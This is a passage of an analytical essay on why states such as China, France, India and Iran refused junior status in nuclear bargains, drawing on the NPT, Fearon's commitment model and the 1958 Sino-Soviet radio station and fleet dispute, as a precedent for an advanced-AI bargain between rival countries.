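# Why states refused second place in nuclear bargains, and whether rivals would accept it in advanced AI

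## The nuclear bargain and what second place meant

The nuclear bargain is an exchange between states that hold nuclear weapons and states that have none or hold them on weaker terms. The leading power offers benefits or protection in return for some form of junior status. Junior status is a lasting position, set by treaty or by dependence, in which a state gives up a capability that another party to the bargain keeps. The United States proposed the first version in 1946, and most governments have since accepted one version or another. China, France and India refused, Britain took American missiles but kept its own bomb, and Iran accepted a ban on weapons but not a further ban on enriching uranium.

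Governments and researchers now discuss a similar bargain for advanced artificial intelligence, in which the leading country would share benefits or give security guarantees and its rivals would agree not to develop the most capable models. The nuclear cases are the nearest precedent for judging whether a rival, above all China, would accept permanent second place.

### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. The United Nations had just created a twelve-member Atomic Energy Commission to find a way to control them, and President Truman sent the financier Bernard Baruch to present an American proposal. Baruch's speech of 14 June, reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), called for an International Atomic Development Authority. The Authority would own or manage every atomic activity that could endanger world security, control the world's uranium,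 and license and inspect everything else. Only the Authority could do research on atomic explosives. Governments could still run research reactors and, to some extent, power plants under its licence.

The plan would eventually have left no state with a bomb, including the United States, so on paper it did not ask anyone to take second place. The problem was the order of the steps. Baruch promised that his country would stop making bombs, dispose of its stock and hand over its know-how once the control system was working and the penalties for cheating were in place. He built on an earlier American plan, the *Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, which had sketched the sequence. In its covering letter, Acheson (1946) wrote that the authority would take over raw materials first, then industrial production, and explosives last. The United States would have to stop making bombs "at some stage", but not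 when the talks began or even when the authority opened. Other countries would therefore submit their uranium to international control while the United States kept building bombs, and nobody set a date for this to end.

*The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, traced the missing date to American fears about the transition. Vannevar Bush, one of Acheson's colleagues, pointed out that the United States had sent its wartime army home while the Soviet Union had kept its own, so giving up the bomb in a single step would leave Moscow the stronger. General Leslie Groves wanted the stages spelled out to show where Americans would stand if somebody double-crossed them. The technical advisers who drafted the report disliked discussing stages because a timetable implied distrust, and they wrote the passage mainly because they expected someone else to write it if they refused. Truman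 told Baruch in July not to "throw away our gun" until the rest of the world could not arm. Soviet delegates asked when the bombs would be given up, and the majority answered that this would happen once the safeguards clearly gave everyone security.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, had already proposed the reverse order. His plan of 19 June began with a convention against making or using atomic weapons, required the destruction of existing ones within three months, and left the system of control for later. He also rejected Baruch's demand that no great power be able to veto the punishment of violators. In October the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, raised the dispute in the General Assembly. According to the United Nations record of his speech, he accused Washington of protecting its "monopolistic position" behind an international façade, and called this an "inadmissible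 negation of the equal rights of States".

Molotov had a point, because every operating plant would be on American soil during the transition. Wu shows that the drafters counted on this to keep the United States ahead if the scheme collapsed halfway. But Gromyko's sequence would have left the Americans similarly exposed, since they would have had to disarm first, relying on a promise. Smith (1946), in *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*, dismissed it as disingenuous and a way of obscuring the real issue of inspection. Later Soviet drafts allowed periodic visits to declared plants but, in the majority's view, almost entirely ignored hidden ones.

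The Soviet archives make it harder to read the Soviet refusal as a protest against inferior standing. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* notes that Stalin launched a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up the bomb and that he had expected Truman to keep the American one too. The commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council kept it from taking effect. Better terms might have changed nothing. Equal rights may have been Moscow's best argument without being its motive, and the same doubt applies to several of the later refusals.

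### Atoms for Peace

The American monopoly ended with the first Soviet test in 1949. Four years later the United States made a new, much less ambitious offer. Eisenhower (1953), in *Atoms for Peace Speech*, proposed that the governments "principally involved" give some uranium and fissionable material to an international agency, which would store it and distribute it for medicine, farming and above all electricity in countries short of power. Eisenhower told the General Assembly that the great virtue of the idea was that work could start without a worldwide inspection system.

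Eisenhower's proposal dropped Baruch's stages and the promise at the end of them. He hoped that the contributions would begin to shrink the world's atomic stockpiles, but he expected them to be small at first and did not offer to stop making weapons. He said the American stockpile was growing every day. His speech added a material reward to the bargain, which states with the bomb would supply to states without it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957. Its inspections and accounting, known as safeguards, check that nuclear material does not go from civil use into weapons.

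### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty gives and takes

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 turned these pieces into law and ranked states by a cutoff date. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (UNODA, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had done so. India first tested a device in 1974, so it could join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, whatever it had built.

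Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the five recognized nuclear-weapon states to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and forbids them to help other states make any. Article II forbids the treaty's other parties to receive nuclear weapons, make them or seek help in making them.

Article III requires non-nuclear-weapon states to accept IAEA safeguards, including inspections, on all nuclear material in all their peaceful activities. The treaty places no comparable obligation on the five nuclear-weapon states. Exporters may supply nuclear material and specialised equipment to non-nuclear-weapon states only if safeguards apply to the material.

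The treaty contains two promises in return. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, without discrimination, for every member that complies with Articles I and II. It also commits all members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge, but sets no quantities or prices. Article VI commits every member to negotiate in good faith on an early end to the arms race and on nuclear disarmament. It sets no deadline, and the duty is to negotiate. A government that breaks Article II may face inspectors, but no inspector can establish that a government has negotiated in bad faith.

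The treaty's initial term was 25 years, after which Article X required a conference to decide by majority whether to extend it for a fixed period or indefinitely. On 11 May 1995 the members chose to extend it indefinitely, so states that had joined in 1970 without nuclear weapons could no longer regard their lower rank as a trial period. They cannot change that rank by amending the treaty unless all five nuclear-weapon states agree, because Article VIII gives each of the five a veto. Any member can still leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, but it must state what those events are.

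The treaty's members meet about every five years to review it. The meeting in April and May 2026 was the third in a row to end without an agreed document, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the United States insisted on language faulting Iran. Iran rejected that language and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded facilities. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) notes that the disputed paragraph also declared that Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons. That goes further than the treaty, which gives members the right to withdraw.

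### Why fuel and bombs come from the same machines

Much of the argument over Article IV is about enrichment, which the treaty does not mention. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction; nearly all the rest is the heavier uranium-238. Enrichment removes uranium-238 to raise the share of uranium-235. Most plants do this by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. NTI's *A Little Enrichment Goes a Long Way* (2019) puts typical reactor fuel at 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235 and weapons-grade uranium at about 90 per cent.

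A plant that has enriched natural uranium to 5 per cent uranium-235 has done about 70 per cent of the work needed to reach 90 per cent. Of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, seven are uranium-235. To bring those seven up to 5 per cent of the total, the plant must remove about 860 of the heavier atoms, leaving 140. To reach 90 per cent, it must remove only about 130 more, though each of the last atoms takes more work to remove. These counts ignore the uranium-235 that a real plant loses on the way.

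The second part does not require a different technology either. The operator can reconnect the centrifuges and feed the enriched gas through again. NTI's *Nuclear 101* estimates that a plant with nearly 6,000 early-model centrifuges could turn natural uranium into some 40 kilograms of weapons-grade material within a year, enough for at least one bomb, and would need less time if it started from reactor fuel. A state with such a plant has what specialists call nuclear latency, the ability to build a bomb fairly quickly without having built one. Inspectors can check what the plant is making but cannot remove that ability. This is why offering finished fuel in place of the plant appeals to a worried outside power. The customer gets the electricity without the latency, but has to trust the supplier to keep delivering.

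### Guarantees and assurances

Leading powers have offered protection as well as technology, and the terms for that protection are easy to confuse. Steven Pifer, an American diplomat who negotiated with Ukraine in the 1990s, explained the difference at the event transcribed in the Brookings Institution's *The Budapest Memorandum at 20* (2014). Americans use "security guarantee" to mean a commitment of military force, such as the NATO allies, Japan and South Korea have, and "security assurance" to mean something less.

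Ukraine received security assurances, which were weaker than guarantees. When the Soviet Union collapsed, about 1,900 strategic warheads were in Ukraine. Ukraine agreed to send them to Russia and join the NPT. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, the United States, Britain and Russia promised to respect Ukraine's borders, refrain from force and economic coercion, and consult if questions arose. They also promised to go to the Security Council if anyone threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons. Ukrainian and Russian each use a single word for both "guarantee" and "assurance", so Pifer had the delegations agree beforehand that it would carry the weaker English sense. Oleksandr Zaytsev, a Ukrainian scholar on the same panel, said most Ukrainians had still believed they held guarantees. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

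An ordinary NPT member has no more than this, and the treaty itself contains no promise to defend anyone. Robert Einhorn, the third panellist, pointed out that the pledge to go to the Security Council merely repeated one made in 1968 to all the treaty's non-nuclear members, and any permanent member can veto the Council's response.

Hoffman, in *Assurances Are Not Guarantees*, draws the line differently, saying that an assurance lists what a state will not do and a guarantee lists what it will do. This distinction is slightly too simple, because an assurance can also promise action, such as going to the Security Council, and Pifer observed that even NATO's treaty lets each ally decide how to respond. The prospect of troops is the better test, so a guarantee's value depends on whether the protected state believes they would come.

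### Four kinds of junior status

The NPT makes some states junior by giving them fewer legal rights, regardless of their technical ability. Dependence on a supplier does not change a state's legal status, but a country with its own warheads can still need another country's missiles, or one with its own reactors can need foreign fuel, and the supplier may stop selling. A state that places its forces under another state's command has the weapons but not the sole say over their use.

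Denial of a technology differs from all of these because it doesn't require the consent of the state being denied. A government can decline to sign a treaty or buy a missile, but if it is denied a technology, it can only do without or build its own. Britain faced this early. The Americans had agreed in principle in 1945 to "full and effective cooperation" on atomic energy, but Wu recounts how Truman told the British in April 1946 that this covered only basic science. Congress then outlawed wider sharing.

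Most real offers mixed these kinds, and governments that could live with one sometimes found another intolerable.

| Country | What the other side offered | What it asked | Kind of junior status | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, 1957–58 | Soviet help with nuclear weapons and submarines | A joint submarine fleet and a jointly owned radio station on Chinese soil | Shared command; dependence on a supplier | Refused the joint facilities; tested its own bomb in 1964 |
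| Britain, 1962 | American Polaris missiles | Assignment of the force to NATO, except where supreme national interests were at stake | Dependence on a supplier; allied command | Accepted, with its own warheads and the final say |
| France, 1962–63 | The same missiles on similar terms | Assignment of the force to NATO | Dependence on a supplier; allied command | Refused; built its own force |
| India, 1968 | Peaceful nuclear technology and a security assurance under the NPT | No nuclear weapons, and safeguards on all its nuclear material | Unequal treaty rights | Refused to sign; tested a device in 1974 |
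| Iran, since 2003 | At various times reactors, foreign fuel and relief from sanctions | An end to enrichment at home, on top of the NPT's ban on weapons | Dependence on a supplier; denial of a technology | Stayed in the NPT and accepted temporary limits; refused to give up enrichment for good |

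## Why a state may refuse a deal that pays it

China, France, India and Iran all turned down terms that included something they wanted, such as missiles, reactors or relief from sanctions. A government that does this may expect the other side to break its word, think the deal leaves the country vulnerable, object to the rank the deal assigns it, or be responding to domestic pressure. The same refusal can fit any of these explanations, but each implies a different answer about what would have changed the government's decision.

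### Promises that weaken once one side disarms

Fighting is costly, so some settlement should nearly always exist that both sides would prefer to war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asks why they sometimes fail to reach it. One of his answers is the commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side will later have both the power and the motive to break it, and no court can make a government keep its word.

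In Fearon's model, state A makes a demand in each period, and state B accepts it or fights. A would win a war now with probability p₁, and from the next period on with a higher probability, p₂. Once A is stronger it will demand more, and B will have to agree. The most A can do to buy B off beforehand is to give it everything in dispute for one period. B still does better to fight at once if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

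where c is B's cost of war and δ, the discount factor, is the value today of one unit due next period. In words, B fights if it expects its power to fall a long way relative to what a war would cost.

Neither state in this model is greedy or misinformed. B does not believe A's promise because it understands A's motives perfectly. It mainly fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, rather than an attack. Fearon's example is Finland, which in 1939 refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns did not trust him to stop there, and their refusal led to a war that both governments had wanted to avoid.

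The same reasoning applies when a leading power asks a junior one to disarm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two states divide a flow of 100 each period and the discount factor is 0.9, so a permanent income is worth ten times its amount per period. A junior state that keeps its weapons can enforce a share of 30, worth 300. The leader offers it 45 a period to disarm, which is worth 450 if the leader pays for ever. After disarming, however, the junior can enforce only 20. If the leader pays 45 once and then cuts the payment to 20, the junior gets 45 + 0.9 × 200 = 225, less than the 300 from keeping its weapons.

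Let q be the probability that the leader keeps the promise for good, and suppose that otherwise the leader breaks it after one period. The junior should accept if 450q + 225(1 − q) is at least 300, which requires q to be at least one third, so it would sign even if it thought the chance of being cheated was as high as two thirds. It would also sign if it were certain of being cheated, provided it expected five periods of full payment first. Doubt about the leader's commitment therefore explains a refusal on its own only where the junior deeply distrusts the leader and expects the breach soon.

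Raising the payment from 45 to 60 halves the trust required, from one third to one sixth. The leader could get the same result by keeping the payment at 45 and raising what the disarmed junior can enforce from 20 to 25, perhaps by bringing in a third state to defend it. Only the second remedy works when the junior has no trust at all. A junior that expects betrayal after one period will refuse even if the leader hands over the whole 100 for that period, because 100 + 180 is still less than 300. It would accept the original 45 if it could enforce a little over 28 once disarmed.

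Fearon's later paper, *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1996), made the loss of power part of the bargain itself, which is closer to disarmament. In his model, states bargain over territory, and gaining territory improves a state's odds in a later war. He found that a state will refuse offers it would surely have accepted if its future power were not at stake. In his simplest case, with a discount factor of 0.9, the weaker side takes ten periods to concede what it would otherwise give up in one.

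But the weaker side does concede, a little at a time, because no single small slice is worth a war. In some versions of the model, it eventually disappears. Bargaining breaks down only if the smallest possible concession changes the military odds sharply, as the loss of a river line or the Golan Heights might. The same happens in the worked example. With no trust, the junior would want a payment of 120 for dropping from 30 to 20 in one step, but only 100 is available. If it dropped one unit at a time over ten steps, payments of 39, 38, and so on down to 30 would be just enough to get its consent at each step.

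Whether a state can disarm partway depends on what it is giving up. It can switch off centrifuges a few at a time, or for a fixed number of years, but the step from a few bombs to none is much harder to divide. Fearon's argument therefore implies that a single, permanent concession is the hardest to obtain through a deal, and that temporary limits are much easier.

Powell (2006) traced Fearon's commitment problems to one basic mechanism, and the forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies the argument to artificial intelligence. Separately, Fearon (1998) argued in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that when states expect a deal to last a long time, they have more reason to keep it but also more reason to hold out for better terms. Some states that refuse a deal may therefore just be haggling.

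### Protection in place of a bomb

The higher fallback in the example could come from an ally. In *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, Monteiro and Debs (2014) concluded that the only states that decide they need the bomb are very powerful ones and weak ones without an ironclad security guarantee. Their book *Nuclear Politics* (2016) develops the theory at length.

On this account, a state builds a bomb only if it is willing and has the opportunity. It is willing if the gain in security exceeds the cost of the programme, which happens only when it faces a serious threat. It has the opportunity if no enemy can credibly threaten to destroy the programme before it produces a bomb. Strong states have that opportunity because a war against them would be expensive.

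An ally affects the two conditions in opposite directions. If it reliably protects all of the junior state's security interests, the junior state has no reason to build a bomb. But the ally also deters enemies from bombing the junior state's laboratories. An ally strong enough to deter attacks but not reliable enough to protect all of those interests therefore creates the conditions for a new nuclear power. Debs and Monteiro find no weak state that got the bomb without such an ally, and no state, weak or strong, that got it without facing a grave threat.

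On this theory, a leading power can hold back a weak ally by threatening to abandon it, as Washington did with Taiwan. The threat fails against an ally strong enough to build a bomb alone. The leader must then either offer more protection, such as troops or a public pledge, or accept the bomb. Money and courtesy play almost no part. If the theory is right, states that refused a deal should have changed their minds for a better guarantee of protection but not for a larger payment.

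The weak point is the word "reliably", because once a state has built a bomb, a researcher can nearly always find some interest that its ally did not cover. Scott Sagan (1996) had already criticized this kind of working backwards, from the decision to the threat that "must" have caused it, in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* Debs and Monteiro respond with detailed histories of sixteen countries, which is the right kind of response, since statistical studies disagree about how much an ally's troops or weapons reduce the demand for a bomb. Their theory is also limited to explaining who acquires weapons, not who refuses a treaty, and a government can reject the treaty without ever building a weapon.

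American allies are now asking how reliable their guarantees are. Betts (2025), in *Nervous Allies and Trump*, argues that interest in sharing control of nuclear weapons has revived because threats have grown, the United States has become less reliable, and the old reasons for not building an independent force remain. Of the 42 experts Chevreuil (2026) interviewed, 40 confirmed that people in their circles often discuss "friendly proliferation", the idea that states on good terms with Washington might acquire their own nuclear weapons.

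### Rank and fair procedure

If the junior in the worked example trusted the leader completely, it would gain 15 a period by disarming, the difference between 45 and 30. It would still refuse if it valued the standing it would lose at more than 15. Neither Fearon's argument nor the security theory includes this loss.

*Status Seekers* (2010), by Deborah Larson and Alexei Shevchenko, applies to states the psychology of how people react when their group ranks below another. A lower-ranked state can imitate the leading states in the hope of being admitted, compete with them at whatever confers rank, or look for a different field in which to excel. It is likely to imitate them while it believes they let newcomers in. If they do not, it will compete when it thinks the ranking is unjust or unstable, and otherwise turn to another field. A state that accepts a junior place can therefore still hope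 for admission only if the place is temporary.

Rohan Mukherjee's *Ascending Order* (2022) focuses more on rules. Mukherjee argues that rising powers want to stand as equals with the established ones, and that they judge an institution by whether its top rank is open to them and whether its procedures are fair. A rising power may accept burdensome limits from an open and fair institution but fight a closed and unfair one that benefits it. His cases are the United States and the maritime law of war in the nineteenth century, Japan and naval arms control between the world wars, and India and the NPT. If Mukherjee is right, a rising power might accept or reject the same limit on weapons depending on who wrote it and whether it also binds them. The NPT is about as closed as an institution can be, because its cutoff date keeps later nuclear powers out of the top rank.

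Sagan reaches a similar conclusion with his norms model, one of three he compares, alongside security and domestic politics. In this model, governments may want nuclear weapons because they believe a proper modern state must have them, like a flag or a national airline. In the 1960s a nuclear test brought prestige, but by the 1990s most governments regarded one as irresponsible, a change Sagan credits largely to the NPT. He suggested offering Japan, Germany and India permanent seats on the UN Security Council if they remained without nuclear weapons. This would reward them with status, although a seat with a veto would also bring real power.

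### Leaders and coalitions at home

In *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006), Jacques Hymans focuses on the leader rather than the state. He expects the strongest push for a bomb from an "oppositional nationalist", a leader who sees the main foreign rival as fundamentally hostile and their own nation as that rival's equal or better. A bomb appeals to both the fear and the pride that these views produce. Leaders with the pride but not the fear may insist on an independent nuclear industry and resent the treaty without wanting weapons. Hymans put Argentina's leaders in this group.

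Debs and Monteiro ask where such beliefs come from, since a leader's sense of threat must depend partly on the country's actual enemies. The objection is fair, but if two leaders face the same enemies and receive the same offer yet answer differently, something else must explain the difference.

Sagan's domestic politics model explains nuclear programmes by the interests of groups within the state. The nuclear establishment wants budgets, branches of the armed forces want new missions, and politicians want votes. A coalition of these groups can talk up a foreign threat to justify a project it already favours. An outside power cannot easily win them over with benefits to the nation as a whole, because those benefits do not go to them.

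South Africa's nuclear program, which built six bombs and then dismantled them, looks more like a project of the nuclear and mining industries than a response to Cuban troops in Angola. President de Klerk told parliament in 1993 that the bombs were a response to Soviet expansion in southern Africa, especially after the Cuban buildup in Angola from 1975. But Sagan notes that research had started in 1971 on the authority of the minister of mines, and that scientists tested a scale model in May 1974. Nobody consulted the military about the design, and the first device was too large for an aircraft to deliver.

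It is harder to tell why South Africa ended the programme. De Klerk asked for a report on dismantling the bombs in September 1989, before the Berlin Wall fell, and officials later burned the programme's records before announcing that it had existed. Sagan infers that they feared what an African National Congress government would inherit. He may well be right, but the agreement on independence for neighbouring Namibia dated from 1988, so the outside threat had already begun to shrink when de Klerk took office.

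### What would have changed the answer

The explanations differ most usefully in the concessions that should have worked.

| Explanation | Concession most likely to win acceptance | What private records should contain | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Smaller steps, or terms that leave the junior able to punish a breach | Worry about what the other side will demand later | Refusal of a deal the other side could not profitably break |
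| Security | A firmer guarantee | Doubts that the ally would fight | Refusal even after officials came to believe the guarantee |
| Status | Equal rules or a place among those who decide, with no extra money or protection | Complaints about rank that nobody meant for publication | Acceptance of the same inferior rank once the price rose |
| Leaders and domestic politics | None; a new leader or coalition gives a new answer to the same offer | Lobbying, and decisions made without the defence ministry | The same answer from successive governments with opposed views |

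These tests separate the explanations less cleanly than the table suggests. If a better guarantee changes the answer, that supports the security theory, but it also fits Fearon's argument, because the guarantee lets the junior state enforce more after it disarms. If more money changes the answer, the government may have been haggling, or the payment may have outweighed its distrust or wounded pride. Continued refusal after a much larger offer is more informative, because it makes simple haggling unlikely. If formal equality changes the answer, the reason is ambiguous when equality comes with a veto, because a veto also protects the junior state from later changes to the rules.

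Real offers also tend to change several terms at once. Ukraine received American money along with its security assurances, and it would have faced economic penalties if it had kept the warheads. Sagan thinks the NPT mattered too, because under the treaty a Ukraine that kept its weapons would have joined Iraq and North Korea rather than France and China. The treaty also let politicians present American payments as help with an international obligation, when they might otherwise have looked like a sale of the weapons. The question was an open one in Ukraine, where polls found that support for keeping the arsenal rose from 18 per cent in May 1992 to as much as 45 per cent in the summer of 1993. Sagan concedes that nobody can know what Ukraine would have done without the treaty, and we cannot tell from a single successful package which part of it was decisive.

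The most useful cases are therefore those in which a state received an offer more than once, with one main term changed, or in which two states in similar danger received the same offer. Papers that officials wrote before the decision are better evidence than speeches and memoirs, because leaders have an interest in claiming afterwards that they served national security.

### Can talk of status be a cover?

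A government that wants a bomb for military reasons has a strong incentive to complain of discrimination, because the complaint wins sympathy abroad without admitting fear or giving anything up. Moscow's demand for equal rights in 1946 may have been an example. Debs and Monteiro argue that no state has acquired nuclear weapons without believing itself in serious danger, however much it wanted prestige, and that much of what other scholars describe as persuasion by the NPT's norms could equally be coercion by nuclear-armed states. *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation*, a comparison of several countries, likewise finds that domestic politics and norms matter but that security concerns underlie both.

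Part of this objection is weaker than it seems, because many threatened states never built a bomb. If every state that did build one felt threatened, a threat may be necessary, but something else must separate the two groups. Debs and Monteiro say it is power and alliances. Status could still explain some of the difference among states with similar enemies and allies. Calling prestige a means to influence is also not enough because, as Sagan points out, it doesn't explain why the same nuclear test earned admiration in one decade and condemnation in another.

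Leaders can use security as a cover too. A minister who wants the bomb for glory will find it easier to ask for money to deter an enemy. Leaders' stated reasons are therefore weak evidence of their motives, and their conduct is a better guide. A government that demands equality only for effect should drop the demand in private once the material terms are good enough. One that means it should be willing to turn down the richer offer or take a poorer one that treats it as an equal.

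## China: refusing joint facilities with Moscow and building its own bomb

In the spring of 1958 the Soviet Union, China's ally and main source of nuclear technology, asked to share the cost of a naval radio station on the Chinese coast. China refused. Less than four months later it agreed to build the station, once Moscow accepted that China would pay for it and own it. Because so little else had changed, this is good evidence that Beijing objected to the Soviet share in the station rather than to the station itself. The dispute overlapped with a much angrier quarrel over submarines. A year later, Moscow withdrew its promise of a sample atomic bomb.

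### What China was already taking

Mao Zedong sought a bomb before anyone had promised him one. *Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012) traces the programme through Chinese and Russian archives. In October 1954 Mao asked the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, for help with nuclear weapons. Khrushchev replied that Soviet weapons already protected China and that China would do better to spend its money on the economy, but he offered a small research reactor. The United States was then threatening China with nuclear attack in a crisis over islands held by the rival Nationalist government on Taiwan. On 15 January 1955 the Chinese leadership approved a weapons programme. Mao told the meeting that China had to succeed now that it had Soviet help, and that it could succeed even without that help.

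Shen and Xia link the growth of Soviet aid to Khrushchev's troubles at home. In 1954 he was still fighting for the leadership and wanted Mao's support. In June 1957 he defeated rivals in his own party, again needed foreign communists to back him, and got Mao's approval within weeks. On 15 October the two governments signed a weapons agreement under which Moscow would sell China equipment for a uranium enrichment plant, supply the gas to start it, help with missiles, and hand over a teaching model of an atomic bomb with its blueprints.

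Moscow still kept its lead. Soviet lecturers could describe only the parts of a 1951 bomb that they had worked on, and the R-2 missiles that China received had already left Soviet service. Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who negotiated the agreement, thought the Soviet Union wanted China to copy its outdated equipment. China took the equipment anyway, and its leading rocket scientist, Qian Xuesen, told the soldiers training on the R-2 that the missile was not advanced but would save them from detours.

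China did not object to joint institutions in general. It paid a fifth of the cost of a nuclear research institute at Dubna, outside Moscow, where many of its physicists trained alongside colleagues from other communist countries. A Soviet team also taught the staff of China's own physics institute, which grew from about 60 nuclear specialists to 6,000 in two and a half years.

### The radio station

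On 18 April 1958 the Soviet defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, wrote to his Chinese counterpart, Peng Dehuai, proposing that the two countries build a powerful long-wave transmitter and a receiving station by 1962. Moscow would use them to command its submarines in the Pacific, because long waves penetrate seawater and ordinary radio waves do not. The Soviet Union would pay 70 per cent of the cost, which both sides put at about 110 million roubles, and China would pay the rest. The passage of the letter quoted in a later Chinese diplomatic history divides the cost but does not mention ownership.

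Austin Jersild's introduction to the Wilson Center's *Sharing the Bomb among Friends* records that the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, had responded warmly to a Soviet request for such stations in the spring of 1956. Chinese officers had raised the subject themselves in November 1957. China's leaders wanted the station but not Soviet investment in it.

In *Report, Peng Dehuai to Mao Zedong and the CCP Central Committee (Excerpt)*, dated 5 June, Peng told Mao that the Soviet side still insisted on investing jointly and would not quickly change its mind. He suggested letting Soviet experts survey sites for the station and leaving investment and operation for later. Mao agreed on 7 June in *Remarks, Mao Zedong, Concerning the Soviet Request*, a note restricted to Peng and eight other senior leaders, but insisted that China bear the whole cost. China could ask for Soviet equipment and help with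 construction, provided it paid for them in cash. The Soviet navy could share the station afterwards under an agreement between the governments. If Moscow applied heavy pressure, China would let the matter drag on.

Peng sent these terms to Malinovsky on 12 June. The same day, Chinese planners sent Moscow a list of 159 industrial projects that they hoped to build with Soviet help. Pantsov and Pivovarov (2024), in *The Secret Negotiations of N.S. Khrushchev and Mao Zedong, July-August 1958*, found a Soviet estimate that put deliveries of complete equipment to China from 1959 to 1965 at about 11.2 billion roubles, including 900 million for the atomic industry. The total was a hundred times the price of the radio station. Mao's government was therefore turning down a Soviet contribution of some 70 million roubles to the station while ordering Soviet factories worth far more.

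On 11 July the Soviets replied with a draft treaty under which the two countries would still build and manage the station together. Pantsov and Pivovarov note that Malinovsky had by then offered to split the cost equally. Mao later complained that the July letter assigned the whole station to the Soviet Union. Whatever the exact terms, the draft did not give China sole ownership, and Peng repeated his conditions on 21 July.

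Khrushchev gave way ten days later, in Beijing. He told Mao that the station should belong to China and that two masters could not run it. He still wanted to lend China the money, and suggested that China need not repay all of it. Mao answered that if Khrushchev insisted on assistance, China would not build the station at all. On 3 August Malinovsky and Peng signed an agreement on Chinese terms.

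Between April and August, the terms changed to make China the station's sole owner. The station's purpose and its location on Chinese soil stayed the same, and the Soviet navy would still be able to use it. For sole ownership, China raised its share of the cost from about 40 million roubles, Peng's figure, to the full 110 million. A government that only wanted better financial terms would have taken the Soviet money. This does not prove that Mao cared only about standing, because ownership also has practical value. The owner of a transmitter can switch it off during a quarrel, but a partner that has paid for most of it has a claim to keep it on.

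### The submarine fleet

On 28 June, while the ministers were still exchanging letters about the station, Zhou asked Moscow for help in building up China's navy, including its submarines. At the time, Khrushchev was scrapping some 250 vessels because he had decided that missiles made large warships obsolete, and his commanders disagreed about what to build instead. He wanted to discuss the subject with Zhou and Peng in person. He gave the message to Pavel Yudin, the Soviet ambassador to China, instead of writing to Mao. Yudin was on leave in Moscow and knew nothing about navies.

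Yudin saw Mao on the evening of 21 July. According to Pantsov and Pivovarov's reconstruction from both sides' records, Yudin proposed that the Soviet Union and China build a fleet jointly, half and half, instead of the Soviet Union simply helping China to build one. The fleet would use ports along the Chinese coast and serve both countries. Mao asked who would be in charge, and Yudin could not tell him. Mao then asked whether the Chinese would run the fleet with Soviet help, or whether Moscow would refuse to help unless it shared control.

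Mao summoned Yudin again the next morning and talked for about five hours. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Minutes of Conversation, Mao Zedong and Ambassador Yudin* records him returning repeatedly to the Soviet half share. If the two countries were to own a fleet together, he asked, why not the army, industry, farming and schools as well? Stalin had kept a naval base at Port Arthur, treated Manchuria and Xinjiang as a Soviet sphere of influence and set up four jointly owned companies in China. Mao said he was grateful to Khrushchev for ending all this, but a jointly owned navy looked to him like a return to Stalin's methods. He withdrew China's request for nuclear submarines and said he would not accept even the smallest political condition on Soviet help.

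Mao was still willing to cooperate militarily. He said Soviet forces could use every Chinese port and base in wartime, as long as they served under Chinese command while on Chinese territory. In return, he wanted Chinese forces to have the right to operate on Soviet territory. He admitted that China might never use this right, but said the agreement had to include it because "it involves the issue of equality". He also told Yudin that China would not send the Soviet specialists home, since it needed Soviet aid.

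Khrushchev flew to Beijing on 31 July. In the Soviet record, the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *First Conversation between N.S. Khrushchev and Mao Zedong, Hall of Huaizhentan [Beijing]*, he insisted that his party had never intended a joint fleet and that Yudin had misunderstood his instructions. He said he had wanted only to discuss what sort of navy China should build and how the two countries might coordinate in a war. He said two countries could not own one fleet because nobody could fight a war with two commanders. Mao replied that China would rather go ten thousand years without nuclear submarines than accept a joint fleet.

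Mao told Khrushchev that he had understood the choice as a joint fleet or no assistance. Khrushchev asked whether Yudin had said so. Mao admitted that Yudin had not, and said he was giving "the essence of his words". Mao had therefore partly inferred the bargain he rejected. The 1957 nuclear agreement did not depend on a joint fleet. At the end of the discussion, the two leaders agreed to record that the question of a joint fleet had never arisen.

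### How far it was a misunderstanding

The best evidence in Khrushchev's favour comes from before the quarrel. On 17 July his colleague Anastas Mikoyan circulated a draft letter, which was later replaced by Yudin's visit. Pantsov and Pivovarov report that its main proposal was a top-level meeting about building up the Chinese fleet. On 24 July the Soviet leadership read Yudin's account of Mao's outburst, and notes of their meeting recorded general surprise. Two days later a further draft denied any plan for joint ownership, but the officials who wrote it were already trying to calm Mao.

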